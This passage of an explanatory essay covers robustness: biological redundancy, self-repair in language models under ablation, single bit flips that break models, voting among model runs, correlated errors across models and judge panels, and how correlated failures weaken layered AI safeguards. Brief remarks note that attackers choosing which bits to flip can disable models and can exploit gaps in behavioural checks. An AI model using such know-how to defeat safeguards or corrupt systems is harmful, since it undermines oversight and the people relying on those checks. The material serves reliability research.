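Frank's main example is the body's defences against cancer. Some proteins stop damaged cells from dividing, and other mechanisms make such cells kill themselves. Suppose a cell becomes cancerous only if two defences fail, and each fails independently one time in 100. The risk is 1 in 10,000. If a mutation doubles the failure rate of one defence, the risk rises by 1 in 10,000. With a third independent defence that also fails one time in 100, the same mutation raises the risk by only 1 in a million, so selection against it is a hundred times weaker.

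The older defences may then get worse over many generations:

| | Failure rate of each older defence | Failure rate of the new defence | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | none | 1 in 10,000 |
| New defence added | 1% | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Older defences decay | 5% | 1% | 1 in 40,000 |
| New defence lost | 5% | none | 1 in 400 |

In this example, the new defence at first makes the body a hundred times safer, but after the decay the body is only four times safer than at the start. It also can't go back to doing without the new defence, because losing it would now leave the body 25 times worse off than before it had one. Frank thinks this ratchet may help explain why cells have so many layers of control. Evolution has to build on what is already there and can't discard a design and start again, as an engineer can.

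Frank admits that clear biological examples are hard to find, because nobody can watch a new defence appear and then follow the decay of the old ones. Frank's best example comes from computing. When engineers began spreading data across arrays of disks, so that losing one disk did little harm, they stopped paying for very reliable disks and bought cheaper ones that failed more often. This shows that the incentive is real, though the engineers chose the trade and could reverse it by buying better disks.

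Living cells provide partial evidence. The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold correctly, even when mutations have altered them slightly. The biologist Susan Lindquist realised that such mutations could therefore accumulate unnoticed. When Hsp90 fails, many of them take effect at once and can disrupt several parts of a developing body. Lindquist also saw a benefit in this hidden variation, since some of the mutations might help if the environment changed.

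### Tumours are robust too

Robustness preserves harmful functions as well as useful ones. Tumours have many of the same protections as healthy tissue, and these help them survive treatment.

Diversity can also protect tumours from treatment. The chromosomes of many cancer cells are unstable, so the cells in a tumour differ genetically. If a tumour has a billion cells and one in a million can resist a drug, the drug leaves about 1,000 survivors, which can grow into a new tumour that resists it completely. If one cell in a million also resists a second drug, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, the chance that even one cell survives both drugs is about 1 in 1,000. However, some cells have pumps that expel many different drugs, so a single change can protect them against both. Treatment works best when all the tumour's cells share a weakness, which is what engineers try to avoid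 in the systems they build.

Feedback can protect a tumour as well. In some cancers, a mutation leaves a growth-promoting protein called BRAF permanently switched on. Drugs that block BRAF shrink many melanomas with this mutation, but on their own they seldom work against bowel cancers that have it. In bowel cancer cells, BRAF's signals also restrain EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface, through a negative feedback loop. Blocking BRAF removes that restraint, and EGFR restarts the growth signals by another route. Doctors now treat these bowel cancers with a BRAF blocker and an EGFR blocker together.

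## Does the redundancy inside a neural network protect it?

Biologists test a cell for redundancy by knocking out one gene at a time. Researchers can test a neural network the same way, by removing parts, and the results are also mixed. A language model often gives the same answer after losing a part, but changing one of its billions of bits can make it useless.

### Removing one part

A typical language model is a stack of two kinds of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier in the text, using several units called attention heads that work in parallel. Feed-forward layers then process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, and after the last layer the model turns this total into a score for each possible next token. Because the outputs are added together, researchers can calculate how much each part contributes to a given score, which they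 call the part's direct effect.

Researchers ablate a part of a network by overwriting its output while the model runs. They may replace it with zeros, the part's average output, or its output on unrelated text. Zeros are the crudest choice because they can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. If nothing else changed, the score would fall by the part's direct effect. It should fall further if later layers depend on the missing output.

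In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a seven-billion-parameter model one at a time as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The score of the leading answer usually fell by less than the removed layer had contributed. In their examples, when they removed an attention layer, another attention layer slightly further on contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

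The effect can arise without dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of units at each step. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied showed it despite being trained without dropout. Dropout had been the obvious explanation because it forces a network to spread the work rather than depend on any one unit, and researchers who had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, suspected that it had produced them. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can cope, but they call this conjecture.

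### How self-repair works

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual statements. They defined

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up three-fifths of the loss.

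They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete, and on average the score still fell. When the same head was removed, the repair was negligible on some tokens and so large on others that the prediction improved. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation in a vision model, where it depended on what the missing block had been computing, not on the size of the disturbance.

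Some of the repair happens because the model rescales its running total. Before calculating the scores, it divides the total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head whose output points in the same direction as the other parts makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that is left becomes larger. Suppose the correct token scores 10, including 0.5 from the head. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but if the size of the total falls by 2 per cent, rescaling raises the score to about 9.7, recovering more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

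Other repair comes from neurons in the late feed-forward layers that partly cancel what earlier heads added. If a head adds 1 to a score and a neuron that reacts to it subtracts 0.7, together they contribute 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Something similar happens with genes that a protein represses, where losing one copy eases the repression on the other. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In one test on Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of the missing head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases.

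Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this second mechanism, and that no spare part switches on. Deleting a part can't settle the question, because it shows only the states before and after. They instead weakened a signal step by step in four models that were judging whether statements were true. A spare that switched on after a failure would stay at rest until the signal fell below some level. What they saw was a response in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights, which oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. (They had picked components whose output favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not be typical.)

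If they are right, a network has less backup than the word "repair" suggests. Rushing and Nanda point out that GPT-2's backup heads do the same job as the main ones on other text, which is some evidence of real backup. It looks more like degeneracy than like a counterweight being removed. But Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same GPT-2 circuit, and seven behaved as counterweights.

Larger models may also have less of this protection. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, gave six models of the Pythia family sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured how far the score for "Mary" exceeded the score for "John", then ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. To compare the models fairly, they looked at the point where each had lost 0.5 of direct effect:

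| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restored by the rest of the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss that remained | none | 0.38 |
| Suppression of the right answer before any damage | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The last row suggests a reason. The small model builds up too large a lead for "Mary" in its middle layers and trims it later, so it can compensate for damage by trimming less. The largest model hardly overshoots. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second family of models, and also when they compressed the heads instead of removing them. But they tested only one simple task, on models much smaller than today's best, so it is unclear whether the trend continues.

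### Damaged inputs

Running models rarely lose parts, but they often receive misspelt, garbled or incomplete inputs. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small networks to continue number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52, 56. They replaced some of the numbers with zeros, always leaving the last one intact. Their main network was right 99.9 per cent of the time on clean sequences, about 95 per cent with a tenth of the numbers replaced, 67 per cent with three tenths replaced and 23 per cent with half replaced.

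No single layer's attention heads seemed to be responsible. When the researchers made all eight heads in one layer attend equally to all earlier positions, accuracy with a tenth of the numbers missing stayed at about 95 per cent. That figure is an average over the ten layers, so one layer could still matter more than the others. The researchers also copied internal states from an undamaged run into a damaged one, and found that early layers were most sensitive at the damaged positions and late layers at the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

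Garg and Beck emphasise that the networks recovered without training on damaged sequences. However, both of their small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switched off a tenth of the units it applied to at each step. Training therefore included random damage inside the network, though not in the input, and the experiment can't show how much that helped them recover.

Much of the redundancy here is in the input. Two neighbouring numbers are enough to work out a constant step, so a long sequence with half its numbers missing usually still determines the answer. The network hadn't initially learned to use all of this information. After further training on sequences with half the numbers missing, its accuracy fell to one half only when 90 per cent of the numbers were missing, compared with 40 per cent before the training. Its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed. Training on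 sequences with 90 per cent missing cut accuracy on clean sequences to 60 per cent.

The same study tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on school science, common sense and reading comprehension. Deleting words, or replacing them with words like "the" and "of", did the most harm, scrambling spelling did less, and adding irrelevant sentences did the least. None of these changes altered the correct answer or the multiple-choice options, so a model could sometimes have picked the right option without understanding the question.

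A program can detect some failed recoveries early. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to read the model's internal state after the first layer and estimate the risk of a wrong answer. The tenth of inputs with the highest estimated risk contained 16 to 33 per cent of the failures, depending on the conditions. A random choice would catch 10 per cent, so the classifier does better than chance but still misses most failures.

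### One bit among billions

Radiation or low voltage can flip the bits in memory that store a model's weights. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, simulated this in OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million parameters. In each of 500 trials, they flipped every eligible bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or about 200,000 bits per trial. The model worked almost as well as before in most trials, but failed severely in 26.

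They judged failure by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 25, normal for this model, means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Liu and Chen counted anything above 100 as a severe failure, and the worst trial reached 6,442. When they traced some of the failures back, they found single bits that could cause a collapse without any of the other flips. They confirmed one such bit in each of three models:

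| Model | Normal perplexity | After one bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25 | 2,480 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 | 428,000 |

A network with billions of parameters can be this fragile because the parameters don't matter equally. An error in a weight does damage in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. In the affected layer of OPT-125M, most inputs lay between −0.2 and 0.2, but one reached about 6, so an error in a weight on that input did at least 30 times as much damage as the same error on most others. The damage also depends on which bit flips, because these models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, in which the highest bit is worth 128 times as much as the lowest. Flipping the highest bit of a weight on the largest input can therefore do nearly 4,000 times as much damage as flipping the lowest bit of a weight on an ordinary input.

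Such bits may be extremely rare. In 1,000 random trials on each of four larger models, the failure rates were 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.4 per cent. The highest rate was for Qwen2.5-7B, in which each trial flipped about 16 million of roughly 52 billion bits. If each failure came from a single critical bit, about 115 such bits would be enough to explain that rate. A single random flip would then hit one of them about once in 450 million tries, and an engineer who tested the model with a few thousand single flips would probably conclude that every weight was dispensable. An attacker who can alter memory can choose which bits to flip. When Liu and Chen did this, all eight unprotected models they tested failed after 2 to 18 flips.

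Ablation experiments can miss this weakness because removing a part does less harm than corrupting it. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, flipped one carefully chosen bit in a three-billion-parameter model, which made a single weight very wrong. The model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 61 to 3.2 per cent. When they disabled the entire block of layers that contained the bit, removing millions of weights, the score rose to 51 per cent.

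A neural network adds up the outputs of its parts instead of taking the middle value, as the Boeing 777 does with its altimeter readings, so a wild value can swamp the total. The rescaling that helps when a part is missing then does harm, because dividing by a much larger total shrinks the contribution of every working part.

Liu and Chen propose spreading the large inputs across many channels. The model mixes its inputs before multiplying them by weights that engineers have already adjusted to reverse the mixing, so the result is the same apart from rounding. An input of 6, spread evenly over 1,024 channels, becomes about 0.19 in each. With this protection, none of the four larger models failed in 1,000 random trials. An older mixing method, meant for compressing models, did equally well. In tests on four models, the new method added 5 to 14 per cent to the time needed to read a prompt and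 up to 10 per cent to the time needed to produce each token. The method protects only the main weight tables, not some other parameters.

### Finding and repairing damaged weights

Computer memory can guard against flipped bits by storing extra check bits. The usual codes correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but larger errors can get through. Running three copies of the hardware and taking a majority vote of their outputs would catch more, but the extra chips and power make this impractical for large models.

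*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a model by testing its behaviour. When engineers install the model, they run it on a fixed piece of text and save the result from its final layer. Later they run the same text again and compare the results. No random sampling is involved, so the two should match exactly, and any difference means that something has changed.

Longer tests catch more faults but take more time. When 500,000 single-bit faults were injected into each of ten models, a 200-token test caught between 91 and 99.8 per cent of them. Running it after every prompt added 1 to 7.7 per cent to the running time. A one-token test caught fewer than half of the faults. The missed faults were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Karamat and colleagues object that a fixed text may leave some weights unused, which an attacker could exploit.

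To repair a fault, the system finds the damaged layer by comparing each layer's output with a saved reference, then narrows the search to particular rows and columns of weights. It recovers the original values by solving equations. For example, if three weights should add up to 12 and the two undamaged ones are 3 and 5, the third must have been 4. The real version uses many such sums and can restore up to 50 weights per layer. The saved sums take up 1.9 to 5 per cent as much memory as the model, and the repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. If a clean copy of the damaged weights is available, copying them back is an alternative, and it restored the model's full accuracy in every case that Karamat and colleagues tested.

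This is a feedback loop whose set point is the saved result. It can keep the weights at the values they had at installation, whether or not those values were good.

### Errors the whole network has learned

A network best withstands disturbances that leave the right answer available elsewhere, such as in its other heads or in the undamaged part of the input. But if the network learned a design fault in training, it may contain no right answer to recover.

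The model from earlier learned the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Training adjusts all the weights together, so many parts of the network may have come to favour "yes". If a researcher removed one of them, self-repair would probably bring back "yes". None of the studies above tested this, and McGrath and colleagues used only facts that their model could complete correctly. But they measured the score of whichever answer the model already favoured, and none of the known mechanisms of self-repair depends on whether that answer is true. Late layers push against the leading answer even when it is right, so their opposition doesn't indicate a mistake. Von Neumann's restoring stage also strengthened the majority signal whether or not it was correct.

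Not every learned answer has such broad support. In the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the classification of a statement as true or false. A wrong answer that depended on so few neurons might be easier to change, but the network would still need outside information to show that it was wrong, which repairing the memory can't supply. For example, if a stray particle damaged the weights behind the Great Wall myth, a system like LM-Fix would restore the myth along with the weights.

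## When does voting among AI models correct errors?

Many of a language model's mistakes are ones that a second run would avoid, and voting can remove nearly all of these. In 2025 a small model made more than a million decisions in a row without an error because each was settled by a vote. But a vote among copies of a network can't correct an error that the network learned, and neither can repairing the network's memory.

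### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but failed almost every time with more. A model that erred once in a thousand moves on average would have practically no chance of getting through a million without a mistake.

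The experiment split the task into single moves. For each move, a program started fresh runs of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The strategy was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move of another disk. Each run replied with the next move and the resulting position. The program kept asking until one reply had k more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next step.

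Suppose each vote is wrong with probability p, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a mirror sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones and the mirror has k fewer, so the original is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. This is true of every such pair of sequences, and therefore

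chance that the wrong answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p = 0.01 and the votes are independent, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong result on one step | Chance of a perfect million-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

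A developer who wanted at least a 90 per cent chance of a perfect run would need a lead of k = 4 votes. A task of a trillion steps would need only k = 7. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, because raising k by one allows a task about 99 times as long. Each step also takes few votes, about 4.1 on average for a lead of four at this accuracy.

Voting on longer stretches of work would take far more replies. If the model planned 1,000 moves at a time with the same accuracy per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so the program would need tens of thousands of replies to collect a single correct vote. Lyons and Vanderkulk found a similar advantage in hardware from voting on small modules instead of whole computers.

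Meyerson and colleagues tested a sample of moves and estimated that k = 3 would be enough for their model. The full run finished without a wrong move, and the great majority of steps needed only the first three votes.

The task suited the method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy and the steps were nearly all alike. A short conventional program could have solved the puzzle without a language model, but the researchers chose it to test how reliably models carry out instructions rather than their ability to plan. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, the models also voted on how to divide each problem. With enough votes, they multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached 95 per cent accuracy on six-digit numbers.

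### Errors that every copy repeats

The table assumes that every step has the same 1 per cent error rate. Suppose instead that the model's usual answer is wrong on one step in 100,000. A million-step task contains ten such steps on average, and the chance that it contains none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 per cent. Raising k doesn't help, because it makes the wrong answer more likely to win on those steps. A 90 per cent chance of a perfect run would require such steps to be rarer than about one in ten million.

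Testing could easily miss misleading steps. Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. But if one step in 100,000 were misleading, a sample of that size would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

Their run came close to this problem at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some replies treated the first disk on one list, number 14, as the top one and moved disk 13 onto that peg, where disk 2 was actually on top. The two wrong answers in the vote contained this same illegal move but gave the resulting position differently, so the program counted them separately. That split the wrong votes and probably made it easier for the right answer to win.

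Meyerson and colleagues reduced such clusters of errors by discarding suspicious replies instead of trying to repair them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones, and badly formatted replies also tended to contain mistakes. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. On those steps, voting is at risk of selecting a wrong answer. The researchers also suggest rewording the prompt between votes.

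Random sampling alone doesn't make a model's errors independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design for voting systems in business, assumes that it does, because each run uses a different random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices). Different seeds make the runs independent on any one question. But every run draws from the same probabilities, so across many questions the errors are concentrated on the ones that are hard for the model.

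*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as the number of runs grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The right answer can win without a majority. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong ones, the right answer gets three times as many votes as any other. Wrong answers can spread out like this on a sum, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the right one needs a majority.

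On yes-or-no questions, voting can overcome correlated errors if the model is usually right even on the hardest questions. Suppose each vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time on most questions and 40 per cent of the time on the hardest tenth. The errors are correlated, and no panel can have more than about 14 effective votes. But the majority vote of a large enough panel will be right on every question. The correlation only slows the improvement, as *Odds Law* (2026) shows for shared causes in general.

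### Do different models make different mistakes?

A question that misleads one model might not mislead another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models and four options per question, two such models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

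Models from the same company or with the same architecture more often gave the same wrong answer, but so did accurate models of any origin. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. As models improve, voting may therefore have fewer errors to correct, but it may be less likely to correct those that remain because more models may share them.

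Some of this agreement on wrong answers must come from the questions. Test writers include wrong options that look right, and two models that otherwise have nothing in common can choose the same one. Matching wrong answers have the same effect on a vote whatever their cause.

Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues graded models against one model's answers, weaker models got credit for wrong answers that matched the judge's, and models better than the judge lost marks for correct answers that differed from it. Developers often use a panel of models as judges, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes.

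Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven companies. In the main task, they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average error correlation ρ was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel hardly beat its best member on this task, and on three others it did worse:

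| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible? | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two chatbot replies is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli estimates that if the judges had erred independently, the panel would have scored about 94 per cent on the first task. Changing the temperature or the wording of the prompt barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Picking only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating their reliability statistically from the votes, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

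The ambiguity of many of these items can be only part of the explanation. An answer that differs from the human majority on an ambiguous item may be a reasonable opinion, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. On the chatbot replies, which had fixed right answers, it was worth 1.99.

Kohli also concludes that shared difficulty explains little of the gap on the first task, but this is less certain. Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, and items that are equally clear to people can differ in how hard they are for models. Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which versions fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them, may therefore explain more of the gap than Kohli concludes.

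### Problems that defeat every model

Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 providers to measure the all-wrong rate, w, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2 per cent, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8 per cent. The best single model scored 83.6 per cent.

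With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. Some of the 17 may also be marking errors, because a marking fault that affected every model would look the same as a shared failure. Chen had to re-mark all the answers after finding that an earlier marking program had misjudged wordy models, in one case by 26 percentage points.

The all-wrong rate also depends on how the questions are asked. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options and had models write their own answers, they all failed the same 10 of 79 questions from that set. Multiple choice can hide the fact that no model knows an answer, because when 52 models each guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly guess right. No method of choosing among the answers could reliably pick out a lucky guess, so a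 low all-wrong rate on such a test overstates what the group can achieve.

Majority votes in smaller groups also often fail because no member has the right answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examined the errors of majority votes among three AI agents. None of the three had the right answer in 83 per cent of the errors on questions that require combining several facts, and in 76 per cent of the errors on another set of questions. On the second set, a model trained to compare the agents' reasoning corrected almost half of the errors where at least one agent was right, or about one in nine of all the vote's errors.

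A panel's vote is sometimes wrong even when at least one judge has the right answer. On Kohli's first task, the panel of nine judges was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, and 229 of those errors were of this kind.

A router that sent each question to a model likely to get it right could in principle do much better than a vote. Chen built four routers for a pool of 15 models, but none clearly improved on always using the best model. One router, a language model given a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best model.

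### Does mixing model families help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that combining models from different families does very little to reduce shared errors, even though related models share more of them. They had 15 models from five families judge whether statements were true, and counted false agreements, in which two models accept the same false statement. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no output and from its internal state, which they read with a simple classifier called a probe.

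Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false statements. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

So little changed because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. The formula for joint failures gives these results for some invented pairs:

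| Pair | Error rates | ρ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different families | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different families, second model weaker | 20% and 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% |
| Same family, both models better | 15% and 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Here, choosing the second model from a different family gains 1.6 percentage points, but choosing a somewhat weaker model cancels that gain. The pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested had false agreement rates from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a developer learns much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

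Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose models by how they write instead of by who made them. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two answers have in common with a file-compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined together, then

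distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers each compress to 400 bytes and the pair to 500, the distance between them is 0.25, which indicates much shared structure. If the pair compresses to 720 bytes, the distance is 0.8. To remove the influence of length and common characters, Tieman and Markou compared these distances with those between scrambled copies of the same answers.

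They then took the 200 most diverse of about 500,000 possible groups of five and compared them with groups of similar accuracy on ten sets of test questions. The open-ended prompts had nothing to do with these tests. The results per 100 questions were:

| | Most diverse groups | Groups of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the right answer | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Majority for a wrong answer | 11.4 | 12.7 |
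| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The diverse groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers, but the number of questions that all five members got wrong fell by only 0.39 per 100. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from questions that several members still got wrong but no longer gave the same wrong answer to.

Differences in the questions and in how models were selected help to reconcile the two studies. Gorbett and colleagues used true-or-false statements, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Many of Tieman and Markou's questions have several possible wrong answers, so models that fail together can still split their votes. Tieman and Markou also selected groups of models far more strictly. They picked a tiny fraction of all possible groups by measured behaviour and compared them with groups of equal accuracy, whereas a model's family name is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

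The effects are also closer in size than the conclusions suggest. Both falls are about a tenth, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent and from 12.7 to 11.4 per cent. But Gorbett and colleagues' improvement appeared with only one kind of probe, and it was no longer clear when they compared models of similar size. Tieman and Markou's improvement was an average across ten sets of questions, and could plausibly be as small as 0.35 fewer wrong answers per 100. They suspect that the gains are modest because current models are so alike, and that larger gains would require a wider variety of models to choose from.

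A developer who has questions with known answers can use them to select models for both accuracy and diversity. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a model's value depends on which others are already in the group. The paper's method builds the group by repeatedly adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the right answer. On two sets of questions and one of film reviews, this method did better than choosing the most accurate models.

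### Finding shared errors without an answer key

In everyday use, there are usually no known correct answers to check a model against. Disagreement between two models reveals some errors, but in Gorbett and colleagues' study, it revealed only about two fifths of the errors made by the better model in each pair. The other model made the same remaining errors, so the two agreed.

Gorbett and colleagues devised a check that can find some of the errors that models share. Each model separately judges a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Only one can be true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both statements, they have made the same error, and a program can count it without knowing which statement is true.

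Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true statement. The check finds these six, so the models share errors on at least 6 per cent of the pairs. In the other four, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. The same answers would be correct if the false statement were true and the true one false, so no method that uses only the answers can count these four without assuming something about which statements are true.

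After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes too often, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the models' false agreements, depending on the set of statements. The check is least useful for consistent models, which developers most want, because they rarely accept both a statement and its opposite, even when they are wrong. The two statements must also contradict each other, because if both could be true, accepting both doesn't show an error.

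They also trained a classifier to flag suspicious agreements for a person to review, which does require labelled examples. On one set of simple factual statements, reviewing the most suspicious tenth of the agreed claims caught 78 per cent of the false agreements. On kinds of data absent from its training data, the classifier was only modestly better than chance.

### When is a vote worth its cost?

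If a program can check answers reliably, checking is better than voting. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten and usually makes the same mistake in the others. A vote would choose the mistake, but 22 attempts have a 90 per cent chance of including a right answer, and the checker would find it. Proof-checking software can do this checking for mathematics, and tests can partly do it for computer programs. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, worked out when networks of agents and checkers can settle every part of a task. Their theory covers checkers that break down or give no verdict, but not checkers that approve wrong answers, as tests do when a faulty program passes them.

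Without a checker, extra votes from one model are worth collecting if its mistakes vary from run to run. A developer can test this by running the model many times on questions with known answers. Stopping once one answer is k votes ahead then limits the number of runs, since easy questions need only k votes and disputed ones need more.

Voting among different models works best when the models are about equally good. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model on a hard set of questions, and 2 points less accurate on an easier set, because weaker models outvoted the strongest. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three runs of the best model by 2.7 points on average. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between runs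 of the same model. On competition mathematics, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

A panel is also useful when nobody knows which model is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent on the first task, while the panel scored 72.0 per cent, so using the panel was on average 4.5 points better than picking one judge at random. A smaller panel would have been nearly as good, since five judges provided 90 per cent of the effective votes of all nine.

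Disagreements are useful if someone can review them. On Kohli's first task, the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and these included about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. A person who reviewed all 681 could catch most of the panel's mistakes, but would do two thirds of the work the panel was supposed to save. They would still miss the other 29 errors, because all nine judges had agreed on the same wrong answer.

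## Do layers of AI safeguards fail separately?

A majority vote needs most of its members to be right, but safeguards in series need only one, because any layer can stop a harmful output. Engineers call the series arrangement defence in depth. Its failure rate is the all-wrong rate, w, which here means the share of harmful cases that every layer misses.

Suppose five safeguards each miss one harmful case in a hundred. If their failures are independent, they all miss the same case with probability

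w = 0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001

or once in ten billion cases. Nobody could expect that of a single safeguard, but nearly all of the improvement depends on independence. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures had a cause that defeated all five at once, harm would get through about once in a thousand cases, which is ten million times as often.

### Where AI developers rely on the idea

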